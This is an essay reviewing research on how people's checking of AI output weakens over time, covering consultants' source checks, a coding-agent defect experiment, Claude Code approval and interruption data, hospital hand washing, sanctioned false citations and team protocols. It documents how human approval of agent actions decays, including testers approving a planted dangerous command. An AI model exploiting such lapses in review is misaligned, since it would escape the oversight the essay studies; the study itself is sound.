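A consultant who checks reports alone has to decide each time whether checking the sources is worth another afternoon, and it seems less worthwhile as the assistant improves. Evidence from programmers and hospital staff suggests that such checking often fails or weakens, sometimes within a single working day. But people who approve more of an assistant's work without looking may also be getting better at choosing when to look, and most usage figures cannot distinguish this from weaker checking.

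### Why an author stops opening the sources

The author notices immediately how much time each check takes. If a report makes forty claims and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 200 minutes. Suppose 1% of the assistant's claims are wrong. The chance that a report contains no errors is then 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so in about two reports out of three, the author spends those 200 minutes and finds no errors.

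An author who skips the check saves an afternoon, and nothing bad happens that day. A wrong price may come to light months later in a client's meeting, and the author may never hear about it. Authors therefore learn quickly how much time checking takes, but they learn slowly, if at all, how skipping it harms other people.

Meanwhile, the author's trust in the assistant grows, often faster than it should. After checking 200 claims and finding no errors, the author can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. At an error rate of 1.5%, about 45% of forty-claim reports would contain at least one error. An author who stopped checking halfway through would have even less evidence, but might not notice, because unchecked claims look correct too.

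Paying people to find errors becomes expensive for the same reason. If a check costs the author c and finds an error with probability p, the reward for each error found must be at least c / p to cover that cost. For a five-minute check, that is 100 minutes' pay when 5% of claims are wrong and 1,000 minutes' pay when 0.5% are. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. They argue that an employer might rationally prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people more engaged.

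The article adds that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. If so, a shared norm of checking could decay much as a private habit does. But an argument about pay cannot settle whether it would. Rewards for finding errors become rarer when the assistant is reliable, while colleagues ask about missing source notes just as often.

### Reasonable reliance and lost attention

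Checking less is sometimes the right response to a better tool. Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong, L the total harm from an uncaught error, and c the effort of checking, measured in the same units as L. Assuming for simplicity that a check always catches the error, checking a claim is worthwhile only while pL is greater than c, and a better tool lowers p. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* makes the related suggestion that organisations may do better to automate decisions where the AI's confidence is high and move people's attention to harder cases.

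However, an author who loses only part of the time an error wastes will stop checking too early. Suppose an uncaught error wastes 1,000 minutes of people's time, of which 200 are the author's. At an error rate of 1%, a report contains 0.4 errors on average. Skipping the check saves the author 200 minutes and loses them an expected 80, so it looks like a good decision. But the expected loss for everyone, including the author, is 400 minutes. The client and the other consultants lose time even though the author is attentive and has judged the assistant correctly.

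A fall in the rate of checking fits all of these explanations, so researchers need other data to tell them apart. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence that would show whether a person's approval of an agent's actions is more than a formality, including how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also describes habituation testing, in which reviewers receive a materially wrong proposal and the system blocks it before it can do harm.

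Applied to the consultants, such records might separate reasonable reliance from lost attention as follows.

| What to record | Reasonable reliance | Lost attention |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in high-stakes claims | Authors catch as many as before | Authors catch fewer |
| Checking after the assistant changes or the subject is unfamiliar | Rises | Stays low |
| Checking late in a long day | About the same as in the morning | Lower than in the morning |
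| Authors' accounts of what they skipped | They can name the claims and explain why | They cannot say what they skipped |

A researcher could compare reports on which the author's own reputation depends with reports that go out under somebody else's name, to detect authors who stop checking because other people bear the consequences of mistakes.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the error

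Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found both kinds of reduced checking when they interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One participant checked the system's work at first, but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another knew that skipping checks was bad practice and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. A third said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." A participant who discovered that a citation they had received was to a non-existent article described the discovery as a jolt that prompted more careful checking.

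The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an assistant that writes and edits code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a "silent defect", meaning it was wrong but passed those checks. Participants knew from their instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

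They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

Participants rarely skipped checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did something beyond the compulsory automatic check, but in 23 of these it was generic, such as rerunning the example provided. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant. A log of only whether people had checked would therefore record a rate of 92%, more than twice the rate at which they fixed the problem.

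The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they resolved the defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but skill in Python did. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people.

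A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If one good result is enough to restore people's trust, a consultant who finds an invented source may go back to skimming after the assistant's next correct answer.

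Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about the same share of tasks, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from suspicion, since one participant concluded that the questions contained traps. An author working alone rarely gets this kind of feedback, because somebody else has to discover what the author missed.

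The experiment is good evidence that people can feel careful while missing errors. It is much weaker evidence about whether checking lasts, because the researchers did not follow anyone for months, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, so the overall fix rate depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but 8% in another.

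### What experienced users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides longer records, from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each of the agent's actions by default, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

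Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for the moment when they need to step in. This is plausible, and would be a reasonable form of reliance. The company also offers other explanations, including that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more intervention, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving each action. It adds that code is unusually easy to test, so the same shift may be slower where checking takes as much expertise as doing the work.

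People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Not every interruption is a sign of vigilance, either. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures how many harmful actions got through.

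*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how they divided the coding with the agent. They objected more often after the agent had finished, so interruptions alone understate how much people intervene. Despite frequent objections from users who left all the coding to the agent, the resulting code introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone.

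Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports much less favourable evidence about manual approval. Users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate could be entirely reasonable, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. The rejected plans suggest that people still pay attention when a decision seems to deserve it.

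The company therefore commissioned a test for lost attention. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Reasonable reliance on the assistant is a poor explanation for this decline, because a dangerous command is just as dangerous after fifty harmless ones.

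Anthropic used the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached fifty requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, even the early rate is low enough to suggest that approving actions one by one is a weak safeguard.

### Hand washing over a hospital shift

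Hospitals provide a much larger record of whether individuals keep following a rule. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) covers 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, who had more than 13.7 million opportunities to clean their hands. The caregivers wore radio badges, and sensors on the soap and sanitiser dispensers recorded whether they cleaned their hands on entering and leaving a patient's room. The caregivers knew about the monitoring and the guidelines, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death*.

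Caregivers' compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a US health agency's summary, gives simple averages of about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. Compliance fell more when the work was more intense, and it was higher when caregivers returned from a longer break between shifts.

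Hand washing resembles source checking in that people rarely see what it prevents. A caregiver who skips it usually cannot connect a later infection with that moment. But the need for clean hands does not diminish over a shift, whereas the need to check an assistant's claims may diminish as the assistant improves. A caregiver might sometimes be right to put an urgent patient first, but the recovery in hand washing after a break suggests that tiredness caused much of the decline.

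Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue and depletion. They regard hand washing as a secondary task that people neglect when their main work takes up their energy. The consultants' main work is finishing the report, and the check is probably secondary. The comparison is limited because the study measured a decline that rest partly reversed, not one that continued from month to month.

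### Five false citations in Alabama

In May 2025, lawyers from the firm Butler Snow filed two motions with five false citations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. They were defending the former head of the state's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. The court's *Sanctions Order* (2025) shows in unusual detail how the citations passed through three lawyers.

Since June 2023, the firm had required lawyers to get written permission from the leader of their practice group to use tools such as ChatGPT for research. They also had to check the results fully by traditional methods. The group's leader had never received a request. This could have meant that nobody was using ChatGPT for research, or that lawyers were using it without asking permission.

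One lawyer drafted the motions and sent them to his supervisors. A partner added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up in a legal database. The drafter corrected the grammar and typing errors but did not check the citations, because he did not normally check those a supervisor had added. He then signed and filed the motions. The group's leader had not read the first motion. He scanned the second and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes, partly because the partner had already reviewed it.

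The leader told the court that, by mutual understanding, whoever added a citation made sure it was accurate. The group therefore shared a norm about whose job the check was, but the check itself was an individual-discretion safeguard because it left no trace that colleagues expected to see.

This arrangement had once made sense. The leader explained that he and the partner usually took citations from earlier briefs, where they already knew the cases existed, and that in more than ten years of working together he had never known the partner to add a citation without validating it. When the partner took citations from ChatGPT, his colleagues still trusted them, because they were used to him usually being right and did not know that his source had changed.

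The opposing lawyers, who had good reason to look, reported the false citations about a week after the first filing. The court publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. It did not sanction their firm, Butler Snow. The judge wrote that the firm had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", according to the ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. Before the ruling, Butler Snow had paid another law firm to examine more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and that firm found no other fabricated citations. Butler Snow's lawyers could therefore have checked each other's citations for years without finding an invented case.

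Butler Snow promised a new procedure in which someone confirms before filing that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. A second check can also fail. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that in 2026 staff at another firm had not followed its AI policy, and the firm's separate review of citations also missed the errors.

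### When specialists lose track of one another's work

The Alabama lawyers' trust depended on knowing how their colleagues worked, and that knowledge had gone out of date. In *AI-human learning systems*, Anderson, Figge and Lewis (2025) used a simulation to explore how AI might weaken shared knowledge more generally. According to the McCombs School of Business article *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, their model draws on earlier work with software engineering teams and tracks individual, collective and AI knowledge over five simulated years.

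The model assumes that individual and collective learning depend on each other. AI helps people perform better in their own jobs, which at first also helps the team learn. But as people specialise, they find it harder to explain their work to colleagues, and the team forgets shared knowledge faster than it gains it. Individual learning then slows too.

Under settings the researchers considered typical, productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level but began to fall after six months. Three years later it was about three times the starting level, roughly 75% below the peak.

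These numbers come from a model, not a real team. The decline could be smaller, or might not happen, if AI gave people more time to talk or if specialists remained good at explaining their work. Even after the decline, the simulated team was far more productive than at the start, so a manager who compared only the first and last years might see a success.

The simulation is about productivity and does not show that people check less, but it suggests another way individual checking could become less effective. A consultant often spots a wrong figure because a colleague once mentioned the right one. If each consultant works mostly with the assistant, fewer of them will have heard the right figure, and a conscientious author may see no reason to question the wrong one. Anderson suggests that teams may need to spend more time in meetings or swap duties occasionally, which would also give colleagues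 a chance to learn where one another's figures now come from.

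## Do teams do better with a shared protocol or with each person's judgement?

Meetings and swapped duties could help the consultants learn where each other's figures come from, but would also take time away from the reports. In a large field experiment, pairs who had to follow a common protocol for using AI produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who used it as they liked. The experiment had serious flaws, and it measured the documents' quality but not their safety. Older evidence from small lenders suggests that flexible people do their best work alongside strict ones, provided they have to explain their decisions to each other.

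### A compulsory protocol at Gap

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. during a company training day. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI assistant available to every participant. They formed 194 pairs, matched as far as possible by type of work, seniority and comfort with AI, and randomly assigned 97 pairs to each of two groups.

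Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. To discourage vague answers, the instructions required every item to include a specific name or a number. One group worked however they liked. The other had to follow a protocol called Create-Out-Loud:

1. Meet in a video call.
2. Discuss the plan aloud, so that the software produces a transcript.
3. Ask Copilot to write the first draft from the transcript.

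Before the second task, the free-use group received standard training in Copilot's features, while the protocol group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", giving it context and asking follow-up questions as they might with a smart intern. Everyone then worked alone on a second document responding to concerns about data privacy, job losses and AI's use of energy.

| Result | Free use, then standard training | Protocol, then "thought partner" training |
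|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score for the plan, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length of the plan | 740 words | 454 words |
| Plans that reached 70% of the marks | 68.8% | 33.8% |
| People who submitted a response of their own | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score for the response, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Responses with full marks | 76 | 67 |

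The average scores leave out pairs who produced no plan. If those pairs count as zero, the protocol group averages about 7.8, roughly half the free-use group's average of about 15.0.

Most people in the protocol group did not carry out the protocol. The researchers could classify 165 of the 194 from their survey answers. Of these, 77 could not meet their partner, 51 met but did not use Copilot jointly, and 37 followed the protocol as intended. Even the pairs who followed it averaged 12.5 points, compared with 17.2 for free-use pairs in the same analysis. Farach and colleagues suggest that the protocol took up time that other pairs could spend on the content. Copilot also had to draft from a conversation without the two employees' knowledge of the company.

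The participants do not seem to have noticed a difference. Both groups gave similar ratings on a scale covering how productive they felt and how confident they were in the result. A team that tried a protocol and then asked its members how it had gone might therefore get a misleading answer.

### Problems with the comparison

All the free-use pairs worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues point out that the difference in scores, about 0.8 standard deviations, is roughly three times the largest effect that psychologists usually find for time of day. Tiredness is therefore unlikely to explain it, but the sessions could also have differed in other ways, such as the load on the network or the energy of the facilitators. Nearly half the classified participants could not meet, so if connections were worse after lunch, the same protocol might have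 worked much better in the morning. Pairs who could not meet scored 12.3, almost the same as those who followed the protocol, as one would expect if something about the afternoon had held everyone back. The similar scores would also fit a protocol that wasted the time of pairs who could not meet and constrained those who followed it.

The missing plans are less of a problem for the result on quality. If the protocol had prevented the strongest pairs from finishing, the remaining pairs would have made it look worse than it was. To allow for this, the researchers removed the best-scoring 23.7% of the free-use plans and compared the rest. The protocol group still scored 3.3 points lower.

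A language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the documents and tended to score longer ones higher. Adjusting for length reduced the difference between the groups from 5.0 points to 3.3. Human graders who did not know which group had written each document gave much lower marks than the model but ranked the documents in a similar order, and the model did not noticeably favour either group. The human graders agreed only modestly with one another, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its exact size.

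The results for individual training are weaker still. Among people who submitted a response, 77.0% of the "thought partner" group received full marks, compared with 61.8% of the others. But the researchers chose to compare full marks only after seeing that 68% of all responses had them, and the difference in average scores could easily be due to chance. Many more people in the "thought partner" group submitted nothing, perhaps because the first task had worn them out. When everyone assigned to each group is counted, slightly fewer people with this training received full marks. The experiment gives little reason to think that training individuals works better than coordinating teams.

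None of these scores measured safety. The graders gave marks for opportunities, risks, a usable action plan and strategic insight, but none for accuracy. A pair who included an invented sales figure could have scored higher than a pair who deleted it because they couldn't find a source. The protocol covered how to write together but included no checking step, so the results show that coordination can have drawbacks, but not whether a shared check catches more errors.

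The experiment also did not test a shared norm. Participants received the protocol that day and had half an hour to use it, so they had no time to learn what to expect of one another. Nelson and Winter's account implies that the first performance of a joint routine should be slow and awkward, and Cohen and Bacdayan's card players became faster with practice. A protocol that fails at first might still be worthwhile after twenty reports, although a team would have to put up with poor results on the first few.

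### Drafting apart and judging together

In *Collaboration with Generative AI*, Sun, Islam and Wang (2025) compared six small teams that used AI either on a shared screen or in separate sessions. Sharing a screen helped people coordinate as they worked, but could limit what each of them contributed. Separate sessions produced more varied ideas, which took more effort to combine. Some teams switched between the two as the task became more or less complex.

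Six teams are too few to establish which method is better. Where people worked also influenced how they used the AI. Distributed teams preferred separate sessions, while teams in one place either kept sharing a screen or switched when it suited them. Any difference in results between the methods could therefore be due to where the teams worked.

Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, describe what can happen when separate sessions produce more than a team can absorb. They asked three teams of four AI researchers to produce an empirical paper in 100 minutes. The teams could use several AI assistants as they wished, and a silent observer in each team recorded what happened to the output.

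The observers recorded 33 interactions with AI. The teams accepted the output once and modified it five times, and the observers recorded no decision in the other 27 cases. People may still have evaluated the output in those cases, either privately or while the observers were too busy to keep up. But if a trained observer could not tell what had happened, a busy colleague probably couldn't either, and so could not have objected to a skipped check.

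Participants' comments support the more worrying explanation. Two teams admitted they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". In one team, the assistant wrote a summary of the hypotheses with so many unexplained acronyms that other members struggled to understand it. Another team decided after about half an hour not to use AI to design its experiment. When Sankaran and Banerjee asked what people would change, every team wanted to work through the stages one at a time instead of in parallel.

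Sankaran and Banerjee propose that teams share the context of their AI sessions and stop together to evaluate the output before making important decisions. They present this as a hypothesis and suggest testing it against existing tools with equally good facilitation. Nobody graded the papers from their sprint, which also had no comparison group without AI. Four people with 100 minutes to write a paper might skip checks even if they weren't using AI.

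*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, offers some support for dividing the work in this way. The researchers randomly assigned people to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. AI mainly helped them generate better ideas and was less help in choosing among them, where human judgement still mattered. If the same is true of reports, the consultants may gain little by drafting together but still need a colleague when they decide what to keep. This is only an inference, because picking the best product idea is a different skill from spotting a wrong price.

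### Agreements that teams write themselves

Gap's employees had to follow a protocol that someone else had designed, but a team could write its own. Atlassian's *AI working agreements* describes a one-hour workshop in which a team discusses the opportunities and risks of AI, agrees on standards such as always reviewing AI output, and writes them down. The team then reviews the agreement every quarter.

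In Atlassian's own survey, 82% of participants felt their team had become more aligned on how to use AI. Atlassian also reports that 75% learned about a new use of AI, but describes this as the share of participants in one place and the share of teams in another. It doesn't state how many people took part or mention a comparison group. People who have just spent an hour reaching an agreement are likely to feel more aligned, whether or not they later follow it.

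Still, the workshop could show team members what their colleagues think one ought to do, which the Gap protocol did not. Bicchieri's account of norms requires this knowledge, and an hour's discussion is an easy way to get it. The consultants would then need to see one another follow the agreement, because otherwise it would be just another written rule. Atlassian says teams with regular reviews made the most sustained progress, but gives no figures.

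### The case for individual judgement

The writer of a protocol must decide in advance what will matter, but the person doing the work often knows something the writer could not have foreseen. Suppose the consultants require two sources for every market estimate. In a small industry, there may be only one original estimate, which a trade association publishes and every newspaper repeats. Two newspaper articles would satisfy the rule without making the figure any more reliable. An author who knows the industry would call the association and ask how it counted.

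The team could add a rule about independent sources, but the next report would raise a different problem. Each new rule would also add a step to reports that don't need it, leaving authors less time for the claims they have good reason to doubt. Authors who use their own judgement can spend an hour on one suspicious number and a few seconds on the date of a well-known merger.

Teams also discover better rules through individual judgement, because somebody usually has to depart from the current practice before anyone can see that another one works. In Feldman's housing study, for example, the damage inventory began with one building director.

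The Alabama lawyers filed false citations after a partner used ChatGPT and broke the firm's rule on checking AI research. A critic of individual judgement might cite the case as evidence that people cut corners when nobody makes them do the work, but it is at least as much a failure of rules as of discretion. A defender of judgement can say that a careful lawyer would have looked up the cases without a rule, and that the rule did not make this lawyer careful.

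### Strict and flexible loan officers

Lending provides a better test of this argument than most work with AI, because lenders find out who repays. For *From Ideals to Institutions* (2008), Canales spent five months with three Mexican microfinance companies, which make small loans to people with very small businesses. Loan officers had clear rules but wide freedom in applying them. "Letter of the law" officers followed the rules closely, while "spirit of the law" officers bent them when they thought a client's situation called for it.

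The difference was clearest when a client missed payments. A strict officer would press for the money and might send the case to the legal department. A flexible one would find out what had gone wrong and, if the client seemed honest, might restructure the loan by proposing new terms. Canales describes two seamstresses with similar earnings and loans who had both been good clients. One belonged to a borrowing group that fell behind when a member's children became ill. Their officer restructured the loan, and the seamstress said she had never missed a payment since. The other faced legal threats and made it clear that she would repay a neighbour who had lent her money before she repaid the company.

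At one company, clients repaid 89.9% of restructured loans, compared with 43.2% of the loans that officers sent for legal collection. Elsewhere in the thesis, Canales gives these figures as 80% and 40%. Neither pair of figures shows that restructuring caused people to repay, since officers chose whose loans to restructure and presumably favoured clients who were likely to recover.

Other records from the company also suggest that officers' behaviour mattered. In a sample of its branches, which all had the same rules and served clients with similar incomes, delinquency rates ranged from about 3.5% to 16%. Flexible officers averaged the 66th percentile in the ranking for bonuses, which depended partly on keeping delinquency low, while strict officers averaged the 42nd. However, two regional managers had decided which officers were flexible, and the officers' performance may have influenced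 them even though Canales told them to ignore it.

Loan restructuring began as rule-bending. The company's procedures originally provided only for collection, but an officer named Juan began making informal deals with clients he trusted. His branch manager grew nervous and sent him to the head of credit, who saw that the clients were repaying and worked with both men to turn the practice into a policy. *Rule bending, sociological citizenship, and organizational contestation in microfinance* (Canales, 2011) argues more broadly that central policies cannot capture everything officers need to know about their clients, and that officers can use discretion productively.

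In *Weaving Straw into Gold*, Canales (2014) found that branches with a balance of flexible and strict officers performed best. Branches with a high concentration of either type performed significantly worse. By this account, hiring only flexible officers would be a mistake. Officers were assigned to branches at random, so the mix in each branch did not depend on its local clients.

Canales attributes this to the committees in which officers discussed their lending decisions. When a committee had both strict and flexible officers, they had to justify their decisions by the organisation's wider goals. It was not enough for a flexible officer to say that a client was a good person or, presumably, for a strict one to quote the rule. Having both kinds of officer did not produce the benefit by itself, so a branch where they never discussed their decisions might have gained nothing.

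During the earlier fieldwork, Canales attended more than 15 committee meetings covering hundreds of cases, and never saw one rejected. The committees did discuss how much to lend, however. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether they approved every case automatically or whether officers who expected to explain a case had dropped or improved the weak ones beforehand.

Canales's evidence supports individual judgement when other people can see it. Officers needed their manager's approval to restructure a loan, colleagues heard the reasons for their decisions, and company reports showed which clients had fallen behind. A consultant who decides alone to skip a check has no such oversight. Officers' knowledge of their clients was also partly personal. Managers told Canales that delinquency rose when a good officer moved to another branch, though it rose less if the officer first introduced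 the successor to the clients.

### When each arrangement makes sense

A shared protocol is worth having if the errors it prevents cost more than the extra time it takes. Let E be the expected harm from the errors in a report if nobody checks it, measured in minutes of people's time. Let qₛ be the share of that harm that a shared protocol prevents, qᵢ the share that authors prevent when left to their own judgement, and C the extra time the protocol takes. The protocol is better when

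(qₛ − qᵢ) × E > C.

In the earlier example of the consultants' reports, E was 400 minutes. If authors prevent half the harm on their own and a protocol prevents 80%, the protocol saves 0.3 × 400 = 120 minutes per report. A half-hour meeting of four people would use up that entire saving. Source notes that take the author twenty minutes to write and a colleague ten minutes to read would leave a saving of 90 minutes. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for teams that use AI.

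More harmful errors increase E, which makes a protocol more worthwhile. Interdependence also increases E, because a wrong figure does more harm when three colleagues build their work on it. Variety among cases reduces qₛ, because a fixed procedure misses more when cases differ. If the protocol prevented only 60% of the harm in unusual reports, it would save 40 minutes and might not be worth using for them.

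Farach and colleagues similarly weigh the benefits of sharing knowledge against the effort of coordination. They expect a protocol to help when partners know different things, can connect reliably and have to combine their perspectives. The Gap pairs had unreliable connections and a task that rewarded detailed knowledge of one area, so the experiment tested a protocol in conditions that did not suit it.

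For the consultants, the same reasoning would favour different arrangements for different parts of their work.

| Task | Interdependence | Cost of error | Variety of cases | Cost of coordination | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing prices that colleagues will reuse | High | High | Low | Low, if authors leave source notes | A shared check of every price |
| Keeping a client's payroll file out of the assistant | Low | Very high | Low | Very low | A shared rule without private exceptions |
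| Generating first ideas for a workshop | Low | Low | High | High | Each person's judgement |
| Deciding whether an unusual source is good enough | High | High | High | Moderate | The author decides and explains the choice to a colleague |

A safeguard can deserve a shared rule even when people work separately, as with the payroll file, where one mistake could do serious harm and following the rule takes almost no time. The unusual source is a harder case, because a rule would often be wrong but relying on the author's judgement would be risky when nobody else sees it. The consultants could do as the credit committees did and let the author depart from the usual practice after giving a reason that a colleague finds convincing. They would need to choose that colleague with some care, because two flexible authors who always accepted each other's reasons would repeat the arrangement that did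 badly in Canales's branches.

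## What keeps a safeguard going after the people who set it up have left?

Whatever arrangement the eight consultants choose will eventually have to work without them. If one left every six months, starting with the longest-serving, none would remain after four years. Research on AI at work is too recent to show what happens to a safeguard over such a period, but other settings offer longer records. Psychologists have replaced the members of laboratory groups one at a time, and other researchers have followed franchise outlets, hospital units and an oil company for years. People in these settings often kept only part of a routine, and the part they kept did not always protect anyone.

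### How much a newcomer inherits

In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell tested how long a group would keep a norm that had no basis in fact. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who estimate the movement aloud influence one another because they have no other guide. MacNeil and Sherif describe the design in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. Jacobs and Campbell planted collaborators in groups of two to four people. The collaborators announced that the light had moved 15 or 16 inches, whereas people judging alone estimated about 4. After each round one member left and a newcomer joined. Soon all the collaborators had gone, and newcomers were learning from people who had only recently joined.

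Jacobs and Campbell thought the strongest version, which began with three collaborators and one real participant, might create a permanent tradition. The exaggeration outlasted the collaborators by several replacements, but estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every version. Starting with more collaborators made little clear difference. No one had to rebel for the norm to fade, because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people already there, and the next newcomer learned from those lower guesses.

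MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the norm had been too implausible to last. They ran groups of four teenage boys. Each group started with three collaborators, who kept their estimates either between 9 and 15 inches or between 15 and 21. Groups without collaborators mostly settled at 4 or 5 inches. The table gives the share of all estimates that stayed within the collaborators' range.

| Round after the last collaborator left | Norm of 9–15 inches | Norm of 15–21 inches |
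|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 83% | 28% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% |
| 8 | 27% | 2% |

By the fourth round, nobody in the group had heard a collaborator, so this round most closely matches a team whose founders have all left. The milder norm was still largely intact, while the more extreme one had almost disappeared. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups under each condition, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference is very large.

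Small losses at each replacement compound. If every newcomer keeps a share r of the standard they inherit, rⁿ of it remains after n replacements. After eight replacements, 66% remains if r is 0.95, but only 17% if r is 0.80. The milder norm in the experiment lost an average of about 16% of its remaining strength per round.

MacNeil and Sherif call a norm arbitrary to the extent that it differs from what people would settle on under present conditions, so a sensible norm can become arbitrary without changing. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" The old soldiers at first had some success teaching this to wartime recruits, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still did it. A source check could die out in the same way if the assistant improves and newcomers have never seen it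 invent a source.

A safeguard's survival also depends on how much effort it takes. Weick and Gilfillan (1971), whose experiment MacNeil and Sherif describe, asked groups of three to choose numbers that added up to a target without talking to one another. They gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, and told each newcomer which procedure the group used. By the fourth generation, the groups had replaced the complicated procedures with easier ones. The easy procedures survived all eleven generations, even though other procedures would have been just as easy. Telling newcomers the procedure was not enough to preserve a complicated one. The consultants' check might last longer if authors noted each source while drafting, instead of tracing forty claims afterwards.

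These experiments probably exaggerate how fast a team would lose its check. The participants were strangers with nothing at stake, and in the light experiments they passed the norm on only by announcing their estimates. A consultant can also explain to a recruit what the check is for and object when the recruit skips it.

### When reinforcement stops

Franchise outlets have better reasons than laboratory groups to keep their routines, because they have paid for routines that make money. *The Dynamic Value of Hierarchy* (Knott, 2001) compared outlets that left a franchise with outlets that stayed. Those that left already knew the routine and had what Knott considers perfect incentives to run the business well. They still drifted from the routine, failed to adopt innovations, and performed significantly worse. Knott concludes that managers must keep enforcing a routine even after people have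 learned it. Some outlets may have left because they already wanted to work differently, which would explain part of the drift.

*The organizational routines factor market paradox* (Knott, 2003) asks how franchise routines can be explicit enough to sell and still be valuable. *Cultural molding, shielding and shoring at Oilco* (Bertels, Howard-Grenville and Pek) cites it for the finding that employees quickly stop following even simple routines, such as making a pizza, when managers don't reinforce them.

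The people who reinforce a routine also have other work to do. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* follows 2,444 outlets of an American chain that sold photocopying, mailing and similar services between 1991 and 2000. The routine required every outlet to offer the same 13 products and services, and on average each lacked about one. Regional supervisors opened new outlets and monitored existing ones. When they opened more, the existing outlets in their area neglected more of the required services. The effect was small. Opening ten outlets in a month was associated with about 0.05 more missing services per existing outlet. The effect was weaker still where supervisors had seen outlets close after neglecting the routine. Outlets also tended to neglect more services when others in their area did.

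Outlets without the full set lost an average of 5.5% of their sales, but even that loss did not make their owners follow the routine. A growing consultancy could have the same problem if the partner who used to ask about source notes became too busy recruiting to keep asking. The consultancy may be at greater risk, because clients cannot see a skipped price check the way customers can see that a shop has no photocopier.

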